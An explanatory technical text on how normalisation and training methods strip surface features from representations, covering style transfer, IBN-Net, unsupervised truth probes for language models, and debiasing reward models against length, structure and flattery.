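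Batch normalisation, which is older and more common in image classifiers, uses the same formula but takes the mean and standard deviation over all the images that the network processes together in training. For a batch of these two photographs, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is about 6.2. The first photograph becomes −1.1, −0.8, −1.1, −0.8 and the second becomes 0.6, 1.3, 0.6, 1.3, so the difference in brightness remains. At test time, batch normalisation usually uses fixed statistics from the training data, whereas instance normalisation still computes new ones for each image.

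Instance normalisation seems to help in style transfer by giving images roughly the same style. An earlier explanation was that it cancels differences in contrast. Huang and Belongie tested this by training style-transfer networks with instance or batch normalisation on three versions of the same photographs. On the originals, the networks with instance normalisation learned faster. They kept a large advantage when all the photographs had the same contrast, so contrast could not be the whole explanation. Most of the advantage disappeared when another network had first repainted all the photographs in a single style. Networks with batch normalisation then learned as quickly as those with instance normalisation had on the originals.

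### Replacing one style with another

If the two statistics carry the style, then replacing them should replace the style. Adaptive instance normalisation, which Huang and Belongie introduced, does this with a photograph $x$ and a painting $y$:

$$\text{AdaIN}(x,y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y).$$

The first layers of a trained network, VGG-19, turn the photograph and the painting into channels. The formula then gives each of the photograph's channels the mean and standard deviation of the same channel in the painting. If the painting's channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the photograph's values 1, 3, 1, 3 become 5, 15, 5, 15, so the high and low values stay in the same places. A second network, the decoder, turns the altered channels back into a picture. The method works with paintings that neither network has processed before.

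The decoder is trained directly to produce pictures whose channel means and standard deviations match the painting's, so a low style loss proves little. The pictures are better evidence, because a person can judge whether they resemble the painting. Huang and Belongie also report similar results with a more common style loss, which compares the products of pairs of channels.

"Style" in this sense covers only some of the surface features that matter for spurious correlations. *SAS-Net* (2026), which uses instance normalisation to help align images from different sources, describes the two statistics as encoding global properties such as overall brightness and contrast. Instance normalisation applies the same shift and scale at every position, so it cannot cancel a shadow that covers half the picture or delete the grass under a cow. It changes the overall level of a channel that responds to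 grass, but the values will still be higher where the grass is.

### What instance normalisation discards

The operation is the same for every task, so it also removes information that a classifier needs. For example, a channel that responds to fur might have activations of 1, 3, 1, 3 in a photograph of a bear, and 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 in a photograph of a fish, a faint response to something that slightly resembles fur. Instance normalisation turns both into −1, 1, −1, 1.

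Instance normalisation loses the most information near the end of the network. Many image classifiers average each channel over all positions just before the final layer. The average of an instance-normalised channel is always its learned shift $\beta_c$, so normalising directly before the averaging would give the final layer the same vector for every image. If the normalisation happens earlier, later layers can still use the pattern of high and low values across the image.

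In *Two at Once*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy instance normalisation loses on ImageNet, using ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. With batch normalisation, the network's top-ranked label was wrong for 24.27% of the images. Replacing every batch normalisation layer with instance normalisation raised the error to 28.56%.

To find out where in the network the operation would do least harm, they measured how far each layer's activations differ between two sets of images, $A$ and $B$. They treated a channel's mean activation as normally distributed over each set and computed the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical:

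$$D = \frac12\left(\frac{\sigma_A^2 + d^2}{\sigma_B^2} + \frac{\sigma_B^2 + d^2}{\sigma_A^2}\right) - 1, \qquad d = \mu_A - \mu_B.$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the average and standard deviation of the channel's mean activation over the images in $A$, and $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are the same for $B$. The layer's score is the average of $D$ over its channels. The divergence between photographs and copies repainted in the style of Monet was largest in the early layers and fell with depth. The divergence between two sets of photographs showing different kinds of objects was larger in the later layers, though the early layers also showed some.

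IBN-Net uses instance normalisation only in the earlier part of the network. In IBN-Net-a, certain layers in the first three of ResNet-50's four layer groups apply instance normalisation to half of their channels and batch normalisation to the other half, which preserves some of the content in the early layers. IBN-Net-b applies instance normalisation to all channels, but at only three early points.

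| Error on ImageNet | ResNet-50 | IBN-Net-a | IBN-Net-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 24.27% | 22.54% | 23.64% |
| Contrast multiplied by 1.5 | 40.01% | 35.97% | 23.64% |
| Repainted in Monet's style | 54.51% | 51.57% | 50.45% |

Stretching the contrast does no harm to IBN-Net-b. Its first instance normalisation comes right after the first convolution, where stretching the contrast still simply stretches the activations, so the normalisation cancels it. The repainted photographs, however, raise the error of IBN-Net-b by 26.8 points, compared with 30.2 for the ordinary network, so normalisation prevented only about a tenth of the increase.

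Both versions also do better than ResNet-50 on the original photographs. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because ImageNet's own pictures vary widely in appearance. The improvement depends on using instance normalisation sparingly. Extending the mixed layers of IBN-Net-a to the fourth group raised its error from 22.54% to 22.96%, and using instance normalisation for all the channels in its mixed layers raised it to 23.44%.

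They also trained networks to label every pixel of street scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and tested them on photographs of real streets. Mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones, rose from 22.2% for ResNet-50 to 29.6% for IBN-Net-b. The same design scored 67.0% when trained on real streets, so most of the gap between game and reality remained.

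### Adding back what the task needs

IBN-Net fixes the proportion of instance normalisation before training and uses the same proportion for every image. In *Style Normalization and Restitution for Generalizable Person Re-identification*, Jin, Lan and colleagues (2020) proposed a module that can vary the proportion from image to image. They designed it for recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras, where lighting and colour change but may also help to tell people apart. In *Style Normalization and Restitution for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, Jin, Lan and colleagues (2021) extended it to classification and other tasks.

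The module first applies instance normalisation to the activations $F$, which gives $\tilde F$, and keeps the residual $R = F - \tilde F$. This is exactly what normalisation removed. Two small layers then compute a number $a_k$ between 0 and 1 for each channel $k$, which splits the residual into a part that the task needs and a part that it doesn't:

$$R^+_k = a_k R_k, \qquad R^-_k = (1-a_k)R_k.$$

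The output $\tilde F + R^+$ equals $(1-a_k)\tilde F_k + a_k F_k$ in each channel, so the module mixes the normalised and original activations. A channel stays fully normalised if $a_k$ is 0 and returns to its original values if $a_k$ is 1. For the activations 12, 16, 12, 16, the residual is 13, 15, 13, 15, and with $a_k = 0.5$ the output is 5.5, 8.5, 5.5, 8.5.

The two layers that compute $a_k$ take as input the average of $R$ over all positions. That average is $\mu(F) - \beta$, so the module uses the removed channel means to choose which channels to restore.

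A further loss trains the split. Let $\tilde f$, $\tilde f^+$ and $\tilde f^-$ be the averages over positions of $\tilde F$, $\tilde F + R^+$ and $\tilde F + R^-$. A classifier $\phi$ turns each average into a probability for every class, and the entropy $H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$ measures how uncertain the prediction is. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}^+ = \text{softplus}\big(H(\phi(\tilde f^+)) - H(\phi(\tilde f))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}^- = \text{softplus}\big(H(\phi(\tilde f)) - H(\phi(\tilde f^-))\big),$$

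where $\text{softplus}(z) = \ln(1+e^z)$. The first part falls when adding $R^+$ makes the prediction more certain, and the second when adding $R^-$ makes it less certain. If adding $R^+$ has no effect on entropy, $\mathcal{L}^+$ is 0.69. If it lowers the entropy by 1, $\mathcal{L}^+$ falls to 0.31. The 2020 version for recognising people compared distances instead, so that adding $R^+$ should bring pictures of the same person closer together and move pictures of different people apart.

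Neither part of the classification loss measures whether the prediction is correct. The ordinary training loss does, but only on the training data. If almost every cow in those data stands on grass, a high average in a grass channel will make the prediction "cow" more certain, so training favours adding that average back. The module can discard style variations that do not help predict the label, but it cannot identify a cue as spurious if the cue predicts the label in training.

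Jin and colleagues tested the module on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of objects. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, on three of the four styles and tested it on the fourth. The table shows the average over all four choices of the unseen style.

| Accuracy on PACS | Average | Photographs unseen | Sketches unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 79.5% | 96.0% | 69.2% |
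| Added instance normalisation | 80.1% | 95.4% | 70.8% |
| IBN-Net-b | 80.4% | 94.9% | 72.9% |
| Full module without the dual loss | 80.8% | 93.8% | 73.1% |
| Full module | 81.8% | 94.5% | 74.1% |

The full module gains 2.3 points on average, including 1.0 from the dual loss. The results table has no margins of error, so differences of a few tenths may be noise. Despite the average gain, every kind of normalisation did worse than the ordinary network on photographs. On Office-Home, a collection with 65 kinds of objects, the full module raised average accuracy from 64.7% to 66.1%, but accuracy on real photographs fell from 76.2% to 75.1%.

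Replacing every batch normalisation layer with instance normalisation slightly raised average accuracy on PACS, to 79.9%, but added more than four points to the error on ImageNet. ImageNet has a thousand classes and its test images look like its training images, so the network loses fine distinctions and gains little from ignoring style. PACS has only seven classes and tests the network on an unfamiliar style, so ignoring style does less harm and helps more.

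Newer networks still use the idea. In *RobustSurg*, Ali, Richards and colleagues (2025) put the module into a network that labels organs and instruments in surgical images. They combined it with selective whitening, which suppresses correlations between channels that carry style. On images from a medical centre not included in training, they report an improvement of nearly 23% in mean intersection over union compared with the standard network. The improvement comes from the whole design, so it doesn't show how much the restored information contributed.

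Other recent methods also avoid deleting style outright. *Domain Generalization through Attenuation of Domain-Specific Information* (2025) multiplies the low frequencies of an image, its broad patches of colour and brightness, by a number between 0 and 1 because they contain useful colour information as well as style. *Let Synthetic Data Shine* (2025) uses instance normalisation to separate style from structure, then processes the style further. A survey, *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), still lists the placement of normalisation layers as a challenge and notes that plain whitening can also suppress features the task needs.

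### Removing "Yes" and "No" from a language model's representations

Researchers have used normalisation to look for a representation of truth in language models. They want to know whether a model encodes that a claim is false even when it writes that the claim is true. A probe trained on human labels might learn what people believe, including their mistakes, and for some questions nobody has the labels. Burns and colleagues therefore proposed contrast-consistent search, a way to train a probe without labels, in 2022.

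Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, describe the procedure. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and make two texts from it, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No". One of them is true and the other false. The language model processes both, and an intermediate layer supplies the representations $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$. The two differ in truth, but also in their last word, and the last word usually makes the larger difference. The procedure therefore normalises the two groups of texts separately:

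$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \frac{\phi(x_i^+)-\mu^+}{\sigma^+}, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \frac{\phi(x_i^-)-\mu^-}{\sigma^-}.$$

Here $\mu^+$ and $\sigma^+$ are the mean and standard deviation over all texts that end in "Yes", and $\mu^-$ and $\sigma^-$ are the mean and standard deviation over all texts that end in "No".

In a made-up example, the representation is a single number, equal to 5 if the text ends in "Yes" and 0 if it ends in "No", plus 1 if the text is true. A true claim gives the pair (6, 0), because its "Yes" text is true. A false claim gives (5, 1), because its "No" text is true. Across these two claims, the "Yes" texts have a mean of 5.5 and the "No" texts 0.5. Subtracting these means turns the pairs into (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The numbers no longer depend on the last word, and they are positive for true texts and negative for false ones.

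Instance normalisation removes what all the positions in one image share, whereas this procedure removes what all the texts with one ending share. This procedure removes less than projecting out a direction, which deletes all variation along it. The example has only one direction, so projecting it out would also have deleted the information about truth.

Contrast-consistent search then trains a linear probe $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top\tilde\phi(x) + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, to minimise

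$$\sum_i \Big( \big[p(x_i^+) - (1-p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2 \Big).$$

The first term is small when the probabilities of the two texts add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term is small when one of the probabilities is close to zero, which prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to every text. The loss doesn't determine which side means "true", so the researchers have to work that out afterwards.

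A simpler method subtracts the two normalised representations in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most, their first principal component. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis of the original experiments in which this method was about 97–98% as effective as contrast-consistent search. Most of the performance of contrast-consistent search therefore seems to come from the pairs and their normalisation, with little added by the consistency loss.

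### Other features that pass the same test

No term in the loss depends on whether an answer is true. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe has zero loss if it outputs $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1-h$, where $h$ is any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal. This is because the two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero. The proof does not show that a linear probe can express all these properties or that training will find them, but it does mean that something other than the loss determines whether the probe finds truth or another property.

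An experiment on what probes learn in practice used pairs of texts built from film reviews. The two texts in a pair were identical except that one called the review positive and the other negative. Half the pairs, chosen at random, had "Banana" added to the end of both texts, and the other half had "Shed". The representations came from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

The probes classified the reviews well without the extra words. With them, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and the first principal component separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. Contrast-consistent search gave mixed results over 50 runs that differed only in the probe's starting values, but in many of them the probe identified the random word with 100% accuracy.

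Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that normalisation fails here because the model also represents combinations of features, so the effect of the ending depends on the random word. Both texts in a pair contain the same random word, so if the word only added a fixed amount to each text's representation, subtracting one from the other would cancel it.

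In the one-number example, suppose "Yes" adds 8 in texts with "Banana" but 2 in texts with "Shed", while truth still adds 1. The means over all "Yes" and all "No" texts are still 5.5 and 0.5.

| Claim and word | Activations ("Yes", "No") | After subtracting the means | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, "Banana" | (9, 0) | (3.5, −0.5) | 4 |
| False, "Banana" | (8, 1) | (2.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| True, "Shed" | (3, 0) | (−2.5, −0.5) | −2 |
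| False, "Shed" | (2, 1) | (−3.5, 0.5) | −4 |

The sign of the difference now identifies the word, because the word moves the difference by 3, while truth still moves it by only 1 in either direction. Subtracting the means removed the average effect of "Yes" but left the part of that effect that varies with the word.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried distractions more natural than adding "Banana" to the end of half the texts. In one experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion. With a version of another model, T5, trained to follow instructions, the effect was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

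Farquhar and colleagues say that these probes may detect Alice's belief, or only whether the last word of the text matches the word that Alice used. Such a match would be a surface feature, and the experiment cannot distinguish it from the belief.

A third experiment avoided this ambiguity by never giving Alice's opinion on the text in question. The task was to name the topic of a passage, and earlier examples in the prompt showed that Alice always answers wrongly when the topic is a company. For passages about companies, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search predicted her wrong answer, while the simpler methods stayed accurate.

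The probes failed because something else in the representations was more prominent than the right answer. The representations did encode the right answer, since a probe trained on the correct labels worked well in all these experiments.

### Normalising within clusters

In the one-number example, the problem comes from averaging over texts with "Banana" and texts with "Shed" together. Using a separate mean for each group would solve it. Cluster normalisation, the method of Laurito and colleagues, is designed to find such groups without prior information about what distinguishes them.

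It first averages the two representations in each pair. In the example, the pairs with "Banana" average 4.5 and the pairs with "Shed" 1.5, whether the claim is true or false. Truth drops out because every pair has one true text and one false one. A standard clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, then groups pairs with similar averages. Finally, the method normalises the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately within each cluster $c$:

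$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \frac{\phi(x_i^+)-\mu_c^+}{\sigma_c^+}, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \frac{\phi(x_i^-)-\mu_c^-}{\sigma_c^-}.$$

The means are 8.5 and 0.5 for the "Banana" cluster and 2.5 and 0.5 for the "Shed" cluster. Subtracting each cluster's means from its claims gives (0.5, −0.5) for every true claim and (−0.5, 0.5) for every false one, as in the example without the extra words.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, mainly with the open model Mistral-7B. They used the clusters only in training and tested the probes on representations with ordinary normalisation, so that the probes would also work on texts outside the clusters. The table compares ordinary normalisation with cluster normalisation and gives the accuracy of a probe trained on the correct labels as an upper limit.

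| Distraction and method | Ordinary | Cluster | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, contrast-consistent search | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words, principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion, contrast-consistent search | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion, principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

After clustering, the random words interfere much less with the probes, but the probes still perform much worse than the one trained on labels. One reason may be that clustering deals only with distractions that change the effect of the ending. If a random word also changes the effect of truth, that change remains. The results for Alice's opinion are less consistent because clustering helps contrast-consistent search a great deal but barely changes the principal component.

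The original problem was also milder in these experiments. With Mistral-7B and ordinary normalisation, only a few probes learned Alice's opinion, and most performed close to chance on the reviews. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result about companies either, since both kinds of normalisation gave high accuracy on all three models they tried.

Cluster normalisation does not help when the wording of the prompt changes how well the probe can find truth. Farquhar and colleagues found that placing a paragraph about a careful Professor Smith before each question made their probes more accurate on a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Laurito and colleagues tried the same paragraph with a different set of claims. Contrast-consistent search was 66% accurate without the paragraph and 76% accurate with it. With cluster normalisation, the figures were 65% and 76%. The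 paragraph was the same in every text of the set, so there were no groups for the clustering to separate.

The method also assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about whether the claim is true. Laurito and colleagues say that this seems to hold in practice but needs more study. It could fail if the true claims in a dataset were mostly about one topic and the false ones about another, because clustering by topic would then largely separate true claims from false ones. In the one-number example, a cluster of only true claims has means of 6 and 0, and subtracting them turns every pair into (0, 0). Small clusters can also contain only one kind of claim by chance. The algorithm accepted clusters of five pairs, and if true and false claims are equally common and fall at random, this will happen in about 6% of clusters that size.

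## Can training make a representation ignore surface features?

Normalisation removes the same statistics from every input, whether or not the task needs them, but training can be more selective. Developers can change the data so that a cue no longer predicts the label, add a penalty for representing the cue, or require the network to use the same rule across settings where the cue's relationship to the label differs. Each approach can reduce reliance on a cue that the developers know about. If pushed too far, it can also bias the model towards inputs without the cue.

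### Repainting the training images

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, who designed the cue-conflict test, also tried to cure the preference for texture that it seemed to reveal. They repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, using Huang and Belongie's adaptive instance normalisation, and kept the labels. If $T(x,s)$ is photograph $x$ in style $s$, the network $f_\theta$ learns to minimise

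$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\ell(f_\theta(T(x,s)),\,y)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and the style $s$ does not depend on the label $y$. A cat is now as likely as a clock to have thick brushstrokes, so texture is almost no help in telling them apart.

To check this, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network that used only patches nine pixels wide. Its top five predictions included the right label for 70% of ordinary photographs and 10% of the repainted ones.

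A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images matched the shape in 81% of its cue-conflict answers, compared with 22% after ordinary training. But its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both sets together gave an accuracy of 74.6%, and further training on ordinary photographs alone raised it to 76.7%.

Training on repainted images improved robustness only when the training set also included ordinary photographs. ImageNet-C tests robustness with photographs damaged by noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions. Its error score is scaled so that AlexNet gets 100, and lower is better. The ordinary network scored 76.7, the one trained on both sets scored 69.3, and the one trained only on repainted images scored 77.3. If relying on shape made networks robust, the last network should have improved too, although it was also at a disadvantage because it had not been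 trained on any ordinary photographs.

In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) used edge maps, among other things, to train networks that strongly preferred shape but did not show the gain in robustness. They concluded that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that the preference for shape is a by-product. The rise from 22% to 81% is itself hard to interpret because, as Kim and colleagues pointed out, that score also goes up when a network merely gets worse at identifying texture.

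### Adding counterexamples to preference data

No formula can change a paragraph's tone, so for reward models a language model has to rewrite the text. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this for five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness.

To make each contrast pair for testing, a language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The test compares the two rewritten versions, so both contain any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the majority. By this standard, a reward model should not always be indifferent to a feature. For example, it should prefer the version with a list if people do.

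For the training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs in which neither response had the feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, leaving the preferred response unchanged. The two responses in a training pair therefore differ in content as well as in the feature, and the feature is always in the rejected response.

Fine-tuning on these pairs lowered average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5% and barely changed the average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues call these increases overcorrection. Before the fine-tuning, the reward models had chosen structured answers about as often as people did, and flattering ones less often. With 100 pairs per feature,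 increases this small may also be partly noise.

The form of the training pairs makes overcorrection likely. Suppose the better content of the preferred response earns it a lead of $c$ points, and the reward model gives a bonus of $w$ points for the feature. The loss on a training pair and its slope are

$$-\log\sigma(c-w), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial w}\big[-\log\sigma(c-w)\big] = \sigma(w-c) > 0.$$

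The slope is always positive, so lowering $w$ reduces the loss even when $w$ is already negative. Only the rest of the data can stop the bonus from becoming a penalty.

If two equally good responses differ only in the feature, it would be better to train on them as a tie, with each response counted as the winner half the time. The loss is then $-\tfrac12\log\sigma(w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-w)$, with slope $\sigma(w)-\tfrac12$, which is zero exactly when $w=0$. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite a proof by Moya, Semendinger and colleagues that adding such ties reduces reliance on spurious features without harming what the model learns about the relevant ones. The proof is for a log-linear model, which is much simpler than a reward model. Using ties also assumes that people are indifferent to the feature. That assumption would have been wrong for structure, since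 people preferred most of the structured answers in the test.

### Reweighting the pairs developers already have

Wang and colleagues' method, patterning, estimates how much each existing pair contributes to the bias and changes that pair's weight in training, without adding new pairs. They applied it to a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and trained on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork preference collection.

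The first step is to sample slightly altered copies of the trained reward model, favouring copies that still fit the training data. For every copy, they record the loss $\ell_j$ on each training pair $j$ and the loss $\phi_i$ on each of RM-Bench's splits, Easy, Normal and Hard. If the copies that do better on pair $j$ also tend to do better on Hard, then giving pair $j$ more weight should lower the Hard loss. The susceptibility measures this:

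$$\chi_{ij} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big],$$

where $L$ is the average loss over all the training pairs. A negative value means that more weight on pair $j$ lowers loss $i$.

The next step is to choose a target $d\mu$, the desired change in the three losses. Wang and colleagues chose $(2, -1, -2)$, which raises the loss on Easy and lowers it on Normal and Hard. The weight of pair $j$ is then

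$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{+} d\mu)_j.$$

Here $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of susceptibilities. It gives the smallest change in the weights that would produce the target if the losses responded linearly, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, so Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs and used the absolute value of the weight. They then trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

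They also tried a finer target with fifteen losses, one for each way to split five prompt types into two groups. In addition, they tried a simple baseline that sets the weights from the difference in length alone. They ran the baseline only once, so the fair comparison is with the other results from that run.

| Accuracy | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights, five runs | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
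| Three-loss target, five runs | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen-loss target, five runs | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |
| Original weights, one run | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Three-loss target, one run | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length-only weights, one run | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The length-only baseline did clearly best on Hard, gaining 30 points, but its accuracy on Easy fell by 41 points, to below its accuracy on Hard. The reward model had gone from favouring the more elaborate response to favouring the plainer one, so a gain on Hard means little without the Easy score.

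The baseline's weights explain the reversal. If the preferred response's lead in length is one standard deviation above average, the formula gives the pair a weight of about −1.5, so training swaps the pair's labels and counts it one and a half times. A lead one standard deviation below average gets a weight of about 3.4. Wang and colleagues matched the baseline to the overall scale of their weights but did not tune it, so a milder weighting might do better.

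With the three-loss target, the gap between Easy and Hard shrinks from 45 points to 17. The reward model seems to rely less on style without reversing its preference, but these figures are averages, and the results vary widely between types of prompt.

| Accuracy before and after, three-loss target | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
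| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Harmful requests | 99.1% → 92.8% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 96.3% → 52.2% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

The two scores are now almost equal for chat, which is the ideal result. Nothing changed for code. The bias reversed for harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game.

Wang and colleagues traced this reversal to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and more than a quarter had swapped labels, so the new data partly trained the reward model to prefer short refusals to helpful answers. Restoring the weights to 1 and retraining reduced the accuracy loss on Easy from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the overall gain on Hard remained. The finer target also avoided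 the problem, losing only 1.7 points, but it did worse on RewardBench 2.

The method seems to act mainly on length. The weights are lower for pairs whose preferred response has more lists or headings, but this pattern almost disappears among pairs of similar length.

RM-Bench supplied both the target and the score, so these results are not an independent test. RewardBench 2 has separate prompts, but Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing their settings. Reusing the weights on other models provides better evidence. The three-loss weights raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points for the smaller Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points for the larger 27B, with similar drops on Easy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 processors, so reusing the weights saves a lot of computation.

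### Training against an adversary

A different approach leaves the data alone and penalises a representation that reveals the cue. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2016), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, split the network into an encoder $f$, which produces the representation, and a classifier $c$, which predicts the label. A second classifier $d$, the adversary, tries to predict the cue $z$ from the same representation. In their work, $z$ was the dataset an example came from, but it can be any attribute. The objective is

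$$\min_{f,\,c}\;\max_{d}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(c(f(x)),\,y) - \lambda\,\ell(d(f(x)),\,z)\big].$$

The adversary learns to predict the cue, while the encoder learns to make this difficult and still let $c$ predict the label. A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary makes this setup easy to train. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged, but during backpropagation it multiplies the adversary's gradient by $-\lambda$, which pushes the encoder to hinder the adversary rather than help it.

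If no adversary can predict the cue from the representation better than chance, the representation encodes nothing about the cue. In practice, the encoder is trained against only one adversary, which has to keep adapting as the encoder changes. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested whether defeating that adversary is enough to remove the information. The networks learned tasks such as predicting the sentiment of tweets, while the adversary was trained to predict the author's race (inferred from dialect), gender or age. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance.

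A new classifier, trained afterward on the frozen encoder's representations, recovered the attribute with roughly 56% to 63% accuracy in four combinations of task and attribute, where guessing would give 50%. Using larger adversaries or several at once made the attribute harder to recover but did not reliably remove it. An adversary's chance-level accuracy therefore shows only that this particular adversary cannot recover the attribute.

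The attribute remained encoded, but the network may not have used it. A small amount of leftover information may be harmless if a developer only wants the output to ignore a cue. It matters more if somebody later trains another classifier on the same representation, since that classifier could use the information.

### Penalising information in a reward model

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method, DIR, for reward models. DIR relies on mutual information $I(u;v)$, which measures how much knowing $u$ reduces uncertainty about $v$. Mutual information is zero only if $u$ and $v$ are independent, so it can detect relationships that a correlation would miss.

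For length, let $b$ be 1 if the preferred response is the longer one and 0 otherwise. If $\hat{p}$ is the reward model's prediction of which response wins, the aim is

$$\max_\theta\; I(\hat{p};\, x, y_w, y_l) - \lambda\, I(\hat{p};\, b).$$

Neither term is practical to compute exactly. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss raises a lower bound on the first, so that part of the training stays the same. For the second, let $\Delta h$ be the last-layer representation of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The reward model computes its prediction from these representations, so the prediction cannot contain more information about $b$ than they do. A small classifier $q_\psi$ learns to predict $b$ from $\Delta h$, and over a batch of $B$ pairs it gives the estimate

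$$\hat{I} = \frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q_\psi(b_i\mid\Delta h_i) - \frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q_\psi(b_j\mid\Delta h_i)\Big].$$

The reward model minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus $\lambda\hat{I}$. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would reward information about length. The accompanying text makes clear that the aim is to reduce it.)

The estimate compares how well the classifier's prediction for a pair fits that pair's own $b$ with how well it fits the $b$ values of other pairs. Suppose the preferred response is longer in half the pairs. If the classifier always gives the right value of $b$ a probability of 0.9, the estimate is $\tfrac12(\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.1)$, or 1.10. If it always gives 0.5, the estimate is zero. The true information in such a label cannot exceed 0.69, so 1.10 is too high, but an overestimate is acceptable for a quantity that training pushes down.

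Like an adversary, the classifier has to adapt as the representation changes, and the estimate is a reliable upper bound only if the classifier is accurate. Li and colleagues update the classifier before each update of the reward model. They test only the scores and the trained policies, so their results do not rule out the kind of leak that Elazar and Goldberg found.

The correlation between word count and score over RM-Bench fell modestly, from 0.533 to 0.468, but a correlation pooled over prompts is a poor measure. The benchmark's splits are more informative. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on Hard from 47.9% to 64.4%, while lowering it on Easy from 88.9% to 74.9% and only slightly on Normal, from 73.6% to 71.3%. The gap between Easy and Hard therefore shrank from 41 points to 10.5.

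Li and colleagues nevertheless recommend $\lambda=1$, because the stronger penalty considerably lowered accuracy on RewardBench, which they describe as overcorrection. Which setting is better depends on the benchmark. Unlike RM-Bench, RewardBench does not balance style against correctness, so part of the drop may come from losing a style cue that happened to point to the right answer.

When the reward models were used to train policies from Llama 3.1 8B, the policy trained with DIR wrote answers averaging 679 tokens on a set of difficult chat prompts, while the baseline averaged 754. The DIR policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 19.7%, compared with 13.2% for the best of the four competing reward models. Its average accuracy over nine tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 62.8% to 66.2%. About three quarters of that rise came from one test, TriviaQA, on which most of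 the competing reward models also produced large gains.

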